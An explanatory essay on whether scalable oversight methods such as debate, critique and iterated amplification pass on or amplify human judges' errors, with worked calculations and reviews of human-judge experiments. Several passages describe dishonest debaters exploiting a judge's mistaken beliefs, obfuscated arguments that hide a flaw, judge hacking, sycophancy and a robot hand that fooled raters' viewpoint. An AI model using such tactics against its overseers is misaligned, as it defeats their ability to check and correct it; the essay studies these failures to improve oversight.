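# Does scalable oversight amplify the errors of its human judges?

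## What is scalable oversight, and when does it amplify an error?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge reliably on their own. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as how to supervise an AI that may outperform its overseers on most of the skills a task requires. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is good enough to accept or reward. In many experiments, the judge is a weaker AI model, used as a cheaper substitute for a human. The protocol is the fixed set of rules for how the judge receives help. Scalable oversight is still mostly a research topic, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols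 in production.

### From human feedback to assisted feedback

The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls the central method for tuning large language models. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

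Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the modern pattern. Their raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, the method assumes that a rater prefers the first clip with probability

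P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Real raters make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so the researchers added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, so a rater who faces an obvious choice still gets it wrong one time in twenty. These random mistakes favor neither option, so they average out with more comparisons.

Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is much harder to see that a long program has a security hole or that a confident paragraph about tax law is false. The reward model learns from human approval, so the trained model can earn reward for poor work that raters approve of. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters saw only flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because in the images this looked the same as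 reaching for it. They also cite people who checked machine-written summaries with unlimited time and still missed over half of the critical errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that, without assistance, RLHF is limited to tasks that people can reliably judge, and that people often prefer an assertive wrong answer. Paying raters to take more care would fix careless mistakes, but not errors that no rater can see.

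### The forms of help

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agenda on the limits of human supervision. AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes the aim of scalable oversight as turning harder problems into easier ones that humans can judge reliably. The simplest approach is to let people question the AI in a chat, as Bowman and colleagues did. Other proposals are more elaborate.

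In critique, an AI points out flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real. This method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that human labelers reported about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI critiques to help them. But a critic can also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

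In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the argument ends, not every consideration about both places. The method depends on a claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

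In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of that model help with the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that this process can learn five toy algorithmic tasks. But a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person, so the experiments did not test what happens to human mistakes over successive rounds.

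Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to rewards instead of answers. A user trains an agent on ordinary feedback, uses it to help evaluate a second, more capable agent, and then repeats the process. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, the user might rely on simpler agents that summarise the plot and check the grammar. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed the scheme, leaves open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether the process can dampen them. This question matters because the user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level.

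Researchers usually compare these protocols with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong in half of the sessions, while the judge asks questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used only AI judges, treats consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a rater who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself give, so it misleads the judge only when it is mistaken. The paper's consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions without such an article, and 71% of questions with images.

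A judge who believes everything scores 50% in consultancy and would score 84% in open consultancy on those text questions. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore weaker than it sounds, as Kenton and colleagues concede. Comparing debate with the same judge answering alone is more informative.

### Random and systematic error

A random error varies between judges or occasions, so averaging the verdicts reduces it. A systematic error is one that judges tend to make in the same direction on the same kind of question.

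Suppose nine judges vote on whether an answer is right. If each errs 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least five err together, which happens about 10% of the time. If all nine err on the same 30% of questions, the majority also errs on 30%. On questions where each judge independently errs 60% of the time, the majority errs about 73% of the time, so the panel is worse than any of its members. The judges still err independently in this last case, but they share a bias toward the wrong answer, and voting reduces the random variation in their judgments without removing that bias.

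Real sets of questions mix these cases, so an improvement in the overall error rate can hide a worse error rate on the hard questions. Suppose each judge errs 20% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 60% of the time on the remaining, harder quarter. A single judge errs on 30% overall, while the panel of nine errs on about 20%. But on the hard quarter the error rate rises from 60% to 73%, and nearly all of the panel's mistakes are there.

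*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for what lies between full independence and full agreement. With K judges, an error rate of ε for each, and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

For nine judges who each err 30% of the time, this comes to 0.023 if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.117 if the correlation is one half, compared with 0.21 for a single judge. A moderate correlation therefore removes about half the benefit of having nine judges. The formula also covers only scatter, and when ε is above one half, less scatter makes the combined answer more consistently wrong.

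There are ordinary reasons to expect judges to err in the same direction. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways people could put systematic error into a training signal. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated because they work under the same instructions. For example, asking them to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can make them favour evasive answers. The 10% allowance in the 2017 robot experiments doesn't represent any of these shared errors, and learning from judges' verdicts doesn't remove them. Irving and colleagues observe that a model trained directly on a judge's answers cannot go beyond them, "except by removing unsystematic errors".

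### Corrected, passed on or amplified

Compared with leaving the judge unaided, a scalable oversight protocol can correct an error, pass it on, or amplify it. The protocol corrects an error if a judge who would have been wrong alone gets the answer right with help. It passes the error on if the judge is still wrong with help, or if a model trained on the verdicts makes the same mistake about as often as the judge did. The protocol amplifies the error if it, or training on its verdicts, causes more mistakes than the unaided judge made, or more confidence in them.

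The hardest part of that definition to establish is causation. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges did worse when a consultant chose to argue for a wrong answer than when the experimenters assigned it one. They suspect that the questions an AI gets wrong on its own are harder. A high error rate under a protocol therefore doesn't prove amplification unless the unaided judge has been measured on the same questions.

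Four signs of amplification lend themselves to measurement.

1. Assisted judges are less accurate than unaided ones on some identifiable class of questions. As in the mixed panel above, the average can rise meanwhile, so experimenters have to choose the classes with care. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separate the judges who begin with a true belief about a topic from those who begin with a false one, which keeps a loss in one group from disappearing behind a gain in the other.

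2. Judges become surer of wrong verdicts. Accuracy alone misses this. A judge who put 55% on the wrong answer before a debate and puts 90% on it afterwards was wrong both times, but the square of the misplaced probability, a common penalty for bad forecasts, has gone from 0.30 to 0.81. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) the judges of debates gave probabilities for this reason: a judge who knows when a debate has been uninformative is still useful, while one who is confidently wrong is open to exploitation.

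3. A trained model exploits the judge's error more often than it did before training, a failure known as judge hacking. The judge need not get any worse for this to happen. Suppose the judge always overlooks one type of flaw, which turns up in 5% of a model's answers before training and 40% after it. The judge's blind spot is the same size as before, and eight times as many bad answers now pass through it.

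4. Standards drift over repeated rounds of judging and training. The judge in round ten accepts work that the judge in round one would have turned down, or the other way about. Putting the same fixed set of answers before the judge in every round would show it.

The first three need an answer key, which overseers lack when an AI outperforms them. Bowman and colleagues get round this with a design called sandwiching, in which researchers pick tasks that specialists can do and the judges cannot, and bring in the specialists only at the end to mark the results. This is a sensible way to study the problem, but we have to extrapolate to predict whether a protocol that passes on such tasks will also work where no specialist exists.

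### Sensitivity and criterion

Help may improve a judge's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may change the judge's criterion, which is how readily the judge accepts any answer. These terms come from signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of yes-or-no judgments. Let H be the share of right answers the judge accepts, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting answers.

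The table gives invented figures for a judge who sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted / rejected | Wrong answers accepted / rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 1.05 | 0 |
| With help, readier to accept | 90 / 10 | 59 / 41 | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| With help, better at telling | 85 / 15 | 15 / 85 | 2.07 | 0 |

The judge in the second row has become readier to accept any answer without learning which answers are right. On this evenly split set, that lowers accuracy from 70% to 65.5%. But a good AI gives more right answers than wrong ones. If it is right 84% of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' consultant was on text questions, the readier judge is correct on about 82% of all answers, compared with 70% for the unaided judge. The readier judge also accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers. It is still the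 better choice for someone who wants one question answered, but it looks much worse for training, because a model learns to repeat the wrong answers that win approval.

A judge who accepted everything would do better still, at 84%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that researchers check whether a protocol beats simply deferring to the model under evaluation. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the better judge in the last row scores 85%, barely ahead of deference, even though that judge stops 85 of every 100 wrong answers and the deferential one stops none.

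Kenton and colleagues report something close to the deferential case. Their AI judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or a wrong one, so H and F were close and sensitivity was low. On questions about a hidden article, these judges still scored higher overall than judges of an open debate, in which one debater argues for its own answer against an opponent.

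### Two biases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. In the table's terms, it loosens the criterion for whatever the machine proposes. Not all reliance is bias, though, because a judge ought to lean towards an adviser who is usually right. AISI therefore asks whether people rely on assistance too little or too much, compared with what would be optimal given the model's accuracy. Someone who relies on every assistant to the same degree can trust a weak one too much and a strong one too little.

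Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Irving and colleagues worried from the outset about a related problem, belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic. They ask whether any reply could change a judge's mind if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They expected skilled debaters to deliberately influence the judge's bias, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify "and hurt otherwise".

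The two biases can work against each other. When an AI contradicts a judge's mistaken belief, deference to the AI moves the judge towards the truth, while attachment to the belief holds the judge back. When the AI's answer is wrong and matches what the judge already thought, both biases make the judge more likely to accept it, and the judge has little reason to question it. Casper and colleagues describe language models that pander to their evaluators' views, a habit known as sycophancy, which RLHF has in some cases made stronger. An assistant with that habit will agree with the judge's mistakes more often than it would by chance.

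## How could AI assistance multiply a judge's mistakes?

Sycophancy and automation bias can distort a single judgment. Scalable oversight protocols also link many judgments together, which can make errors grow even when everyone involved is honest and usually right. In iterated amplification, a person's final answer depends on many smaller answers. In debate, the verdict on a long argument can depend on one small claim. Most of the work on this is theoretical and covers how errors could grow and under what conditions, but not how often this happens with real people.

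### Splitting a question into parts

To compare two designs for a public transit system, Christiano and colleagues suggest, a person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, and then split each of these again. Cost might become construction, maintenance and disruption, and maintenance might become several categories with an estimate for each. Suppose the splitting ends with 64 small questions, and the AI assistants answer each one wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the rest. If one wrong part spoils the whole, the final answer is wrong with probability

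1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47.

If each level of splitting divides a question in two, six levels produce 64 parts. As the answers are combined, the error rate nearly doubles at each level, from 1% for a single part to 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28% and finally 47% for the whole question.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their toy experiments. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times, which the system did by halving the number of repetitions until it reached a single shuffle. Accuracy at each level was slightly lower than at the level below, because each correct answer required several correct answers from below. The losses stayed small, but the conditions were favorable. The hand-coded algorithm that stood in for the person knew how to split every question and received true answers to the most basic ones. It could also catch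 some mistakes, because it returned a question mark whenever the answers from below were inconsistent.

Whether 47% is realistic depends on whether one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. A proof fails if one step fails. But a comparison of transit designs can usually tolerate small errors, because a slightly wrong maintenance estimate rarely changes which design is better. If the overall answer stays right with up to three wrong parts out of 64, the same 1% error rate makes it wrong only about 0.4% of the time, so splitting the question has made the answer more reliable than its parts. The high error rate applies to questions where every part must be right, such as whether a large program is free of security holes.

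### Voting on each part

An obvious fix is to answer each small question three times and take the majority answer. If the three answers' errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that any of the 64 parts is wrong falls from 47% to about 2%. If the three answers always contain the same mistakes, the chance stays at 47%.

Real copies would probably be somewhere in between. If half of each copy's errors are its own and the other half are shared by all copies, three votes leave a failure rate of about 28%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 27%.

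Christiano warned early on that a naive combination of agents is less reliable than its members, and that over several rounds the chance of failure could approach one even if it started out tiny. His proposed remedy, reliability amplification, is a more careful version of the vote. Three copies of an agent discuss a problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. If each copy has a small chance ε of having gone badly wrong, the chance that at least two have is only about 3ε². It is more likely, with a probability of about 3ε, that exactly one has. In that case, the scheme helps only if the two sound copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

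In each round of iterated amplification, splitting a task multiplies errors and voting reduces them. If a task has 64 parts that must all be right, and each is decided by a majority vote of three, one round turns an error rate of ε into roughly 64 × 3ε², or 192ε². This lowers the error rate only if ε is below about 0.5%. If the output of each round becomes the assistant for the next, an assistant that starts with a 1% error rate gets worse over three rounds, going to 2%, 7% and 55%. One that starts at 0.4% improves to 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.06%.

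Christiano's own argument has the same form. He argued that the two steps together can increase both ability and reliability if the initial error is small enough. But he described a reduction to the order of ε² as the best case, and expected that voting would more often cut the error by some fixed proportion. He also pointed out that voting only helps if the copies can agree on an answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each copy picks at random, and the copies cannot recognise one another's good answers, then no vote gets the error below 1%. And if a bad copy is much cleverer than the good ones, it can steer them towards failures too subtle for them to anticipate.

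The worrying assumption is that a human judge's mistakes are independent. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together, each of whom might, one day in a million, feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large group is very unlikely to contain two such copies on the same day, so the others can keep the affected one in check. But some questions may mislead every copy at once. Christiano treats these as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. Voting doesn't solve it, and when each copy gets a question wrong more often than not, voting makes the wrong answer more likely, as it did for the panel of nine judges. Systematic human error is a problem of this second kind. If someone always underestimates how much construction will disrupt a city, a second copy of that person will underestimate it too.

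### What each model inherits

Iterated amplification also repeats the person's habits over time, because each new model learns from a person assisted by the previous model. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Such a team would be extremely capable, but no member would disagree with the others where the person is systematically wrong.

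The method also needs relatively little human input. In the toy experiments, the algorithm standing in for the person answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. A separate model learned to imitate the algorithm's decisions and took over splitting questions and combining answers. If a real person replaced the algorithm, the model would also learn that person's habitual mistakes and apply them to every question it helped to answer.

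One of several objections raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a mostly sympathetic critic of Christiano's work, is that this process has no outside check. When DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play Go, the rules of the game determined who had won. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine a network without this check, whose moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. We train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second for another 200 steps, and repeat. Nothing in the loop measures whether the moves are still improving, so if the network's evaluations settle on something wrong, later versions will reach the same wrong evaluations in fewer steps.

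Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. So whether a systematic error persists depends on whether the person would correct it after enough thought. A thousand years of reflection would probably correct a miscalculation but might not correct a moral blind spot, in which case the final model would have it too.

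Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. Every small judgment could be right and the combined answer still wrong, and nobody would be able to notice. In the version of the scheme that he and Christiano discussed, each copy of a person works for at most a day and passes messages to others without seeing the overall plan. He compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which an English speaker produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules for arranging symbols, without understanding a word. If the group invents an advanced mathematical technique that none of its members understands, none of them can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill.

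Christiano replied that systems go wrong when something in them searches hard for outcomes that nobody wanted, not just because they are large. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such a search. He granted that a group of well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and thought he and his critic should settle their disagreement by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

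Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed models that copy a human imperfectly. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He was much less comfortable with a model that only seemed human under inspection, because it could have any flaw that people cannot detect, and the next round would build on that flaw. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He relied instead on a more capable overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning, and on techniques for preventing rare but disastrous behavior. He called both hard problems and said a proof that either was unsolvable would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

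I​n this exchange, then, Christiano defended a research plan more than a finished method.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argues that even a helpful AI could corrupt human values by accident. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Elsewhere he gives the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Our instincts come from a narrow range of experience, so they give little guidance on whether the player may shut the game down, whether it helps to save it first if the player never means to resume it, or whether it matters that an identical copy is running on the same machine. In oversight, AI assistance could bring judges to questions like these much faster than they can learn to answer them. Dai concludes that researchers shouldn't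 begin by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove, step by step, that the AI systems built on them are safe too.

Christiano responded by separating two roles that people play in iterated amplification. As overseers, they teach the system to reason in a way that remains open to correction. He thought training overseers could reduce their flaws but clearly wouldn't remove most of them, so the scheme has to work despite the rest. People are also the users whose wishes the finished system serves, and better-trained overseers can't replace them. For users, he suggested research into how values become corrupted, AI systems that help people clarify what they want, and changes to institutions.

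I read this as accepting Dai's premise. Christiano describes what a successful scheme would need to tolerate, but leaves how it would do so to further work. Experiments can measure whether people's standards shift as they judge with AI.

### One path through a tree of claims

In a debate, the judge rules only on the point where the argument ends, as in the choice between Alaska and Bali, so there is no need to combine dozens of answers. Irving and colleagues picture every possible point and counterpoint as a tree. The tree may be far too big for anyone to read, but two strong debaters will follow a single path through it, each choosing the reply most damaging to the other.

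Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are up to 100. She states a total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so Bob names that half and Alice splits it again. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Numbers up to 2⁶⁴ would take only 64 rounds, though nobody could check them all one by one.

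If the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about the other 99 numbers, a dishonest Alice can answer 26 and tell the truth about everything except 91. Bob can only trace the lie to 91, where the judge rules in Alice's favor. If Alice honestly answers 25, a dishonest Bob can also lead the debate to 91 and win. A 1% error rate on single numbers becomes certain failure on the question because the debaters choose which of the judge's hundred beliefs decides the debate.

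A judge who checked all hundred numbers alone would also have arrived at 26, so in this case debate repeats the error without amplifying it. Debate can amplify errors when an unaided judge would have relied on something better than the tree, such as general knowledge of the subject. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 64 supporting claims, and the judge has a 1% chance of being firmly wrong about each. An opponent who challenges one claim at random will benefit from a mistake 1% of the time, but an opponent who knows the judge's mistakes can win whenever there is at least one, which is 47% of the time. The judge has considered only one claim, but has the error rate of someone who needed to get all 64 right. An unaided judge with a decent sense of the subject could easily do better.

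Irving and colleagues partly address this with their rule for ending a debate. Even if the judge feels sure, the debate continues until a debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Bob can therefore go on to say that 91 is 7 × 13, and the judge can do the multiplication. So the dishonest debater needs a point where the judge is wrong and would stay wrong after hearing everything an honest opponent could say. There can't be many such points in arithmetic, but there are probably more in politics or ethics, where people hold on to some beliefs whatever they hear.

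The mathematics of debate doesn't solve this problem. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm H that labels a statement true or false. In a debate with two moves, Alice wins if she has a statement x for which H accepts her case whatever reply y Bob gives, written ∃x∀y H(q, x, y) for a question q. With more rounds, perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need a manageable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. A judge who only checks a proposed answer can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. But the theorem lets us choose H to suit the problem. In practice we have to use the judges we have, and if H makes mistakes, perfect play leads to whatever answer those mistakes imply.

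The researchers presented this result as an analogy and supported it with one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters competed to convince it by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, which made the judge's task much easier than following an argument in words.

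### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what can go wrong without it. In debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these "obfuscated arguments", both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault.

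A dishonest debater can use simple logic to hide the flaw in an argument for a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Each assertion can be split again in a similar way, and after six rounds the argument has 64 steps, only one of them false. The honest debater can object only that each step has a 1.6% chance of being wrong.

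To the judge, this looks much like a long, correct argument. In both cases one debater defends every step and the other insists there must be a flaw somewhere. A judge who examines a single step of the false argument will find nothing wrong 63 times out of 64. If the judge makes mistakes on 5% of such steps, those mistakes are about three times as common as real flaws. Barnes and Christiano found that judges in their own debates often had to be at least 99% sure about an individual step to favor the honest side, and considered this requirement probably unreasonable.

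Obfuscation leaves the judge almost unable to tell true arguments from false ones (sensitivity, in signal detection terms), so only the judge's threshold for accepting an argument (the criterion) can change. A judge who accepts long arguments when nobody can show a flaw will accept false ones, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting true ones too. More careful judges would not help much, because the debaters don't have the missing information either.

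As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate is trustworthy for arguments small enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many errors. The second condition is the same tolerance that brought the transit question down from 47% to 0.4%. They thought many important decisions meet neither condition, and that the problem might also limit iterated amplification. A person could split a question into parts that the assistants can't answer, and have no way to know this without checking the entire tree.

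Writing out the whole argument solves the problem only if the argument is short enough, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can be impossibly long in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to produce the full argument, which for a large program means documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

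### What prover-estimator debate fixes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the short path through the tree without requiring the honest debater to find a hidden flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and state whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

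Bob no longer has to know where the error is. He can give each step of the 64-step argument a probability of about 98% of being true. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't reliably pick one where Bob's estimate is unreasonable. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with not much more computation than she uses.

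This protection also excludes some true arguments. If a conclusion needs all 64 steps to hold, Bob's slight doubts about each step add up to a serious doubt about the whole. Alice can therefore be sure of winning with the truth only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds even if the probabilities of its parts change slightly. When she can't, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is correct. Rejecting a correct claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it leaves a developer without an answer to any question that lacks a stable argument.

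In July 2026 the researchers published a revision that corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The earlier version had defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others) instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. They now say the protocol mitigates the obfuscation problem under certain assumptions.

None of this corrects a judge who is wrong at the end point. The proofs model human judgment as an oracle that answers any basic question in one step, and they count its answers as the truth. Stability offers some protection against vague judgments, since a stable argument doesn't depend on exact probabilities, but it doesn't protect against a judge who is confidently wrong about a subclaim. Because the judge's answers decide the payoffs, Bob does best by predicting what the judge will say. If the judge thinks 91 is prime,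 a well-trained Bob will give that claim a high probability. Irving has since worked on a formal model of judges with systematic errors, which is closer to what this problem requires.

A proof can't establish how often real judges are wrong in this stubborn way. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about humans and the tasks we give to AI. The physics debates were an early sign of how much the choice of judges matters. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges through an online platform and got poor verdicts, which they blamed at least partly on inattention and weak reasoning. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be about something the judges didn't know. Obfuscated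 arguments remained a problem after these changes.

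## Do judges notice when the AI assisting them is wrong?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether chatting with a language model helped people answer two sets of questions. The first set contained multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The second was about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. The model had 52 billion parameters and was weak by today's standards. People who used it did better than either they or the model did alone.

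| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The figures for people come from four participants per task, who answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group, who scored 84% and 89% alone, because sandwiching needs judges who know less than the model. That is a fair reason, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these people out makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not.

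On the exam questions, the model's help raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The researchers also combined the four people's answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On the 84 exam questions where this vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and the model sometimes agreed with a participant's misunderstanding. These averages don't measure how people did on the questions where the model was wrong.

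### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. If people had gained mainly by cross-examining the model, we might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

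A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knows the answer to 43% of them and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what people scored alone. If the same person takes the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75.

This matches the accuracy people achieved with the model, even though the calculation assumes that nobody spots any of the model's mistakes. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. The model was probably less accurate than average on questions that people found hard, but people could get better answers from it than by asking it one direct question. Still, people can become much more accurate without evaluating what the model says.

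The strategy is also less useful with better models, because the team beats the model only on questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With the numbers above, the person knows 43% of the questions and the model gets 43% of those wrong, so the advantage is about 18 points. If the model were right on 90% of the questions that the person knows, the advantage would be about 4 points, and if it were right on all of them, there would be no advantage.

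This reanalysis is correlational, and hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use. It also doesn't undermine the result on the story questions, where conversation length had no relation to accuracy and nobody could have known the answers in advance. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quote from the story that contained the answer, and then check it. This method uses the model to find evidence that a person can judge without trusting the model.

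### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on subjects that few people know, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online, gave each of them four two-choice questions, and told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. The model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after chatting with the model. They were not allowed to look anything up, but the instructions included tricks that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as resetting the conversation and rephrasing the question.

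People's accuracy rose from 55%, barely above chance, to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly. Offering a £6 bonus for a successful questioning strategy made no difference. Sharper judges might have done slightly better, since accuracy correlated weakly (0.25) with scores on a numeracy test, but it had no significant relation to scores on two of the three other reasoning tests.

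The average hides a large difference in accuracy between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and in 72 of these 192 cases (38%) the participant still got the question right. It follows from the average that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In signal detection terms, they accepted 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, meaning they could tell right answers from wrong ones a little, and a criterion of about −0.6, meaning they leaned strongly towards accepting both.

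The 38% figure overstates how often participants noticed that the model was wrong. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer. In 12 more, the participant succeeded for reasons unrelated to questioning the model well. For example, four people seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, the participant caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the right answer from what it said. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

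GPT-3.5 also imitated each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Only one person's method came close to raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 85%. That person had unusually long conversations, which seem to have worked by making the model reconsider its answer. This is useful, but only if the model can correct itself.

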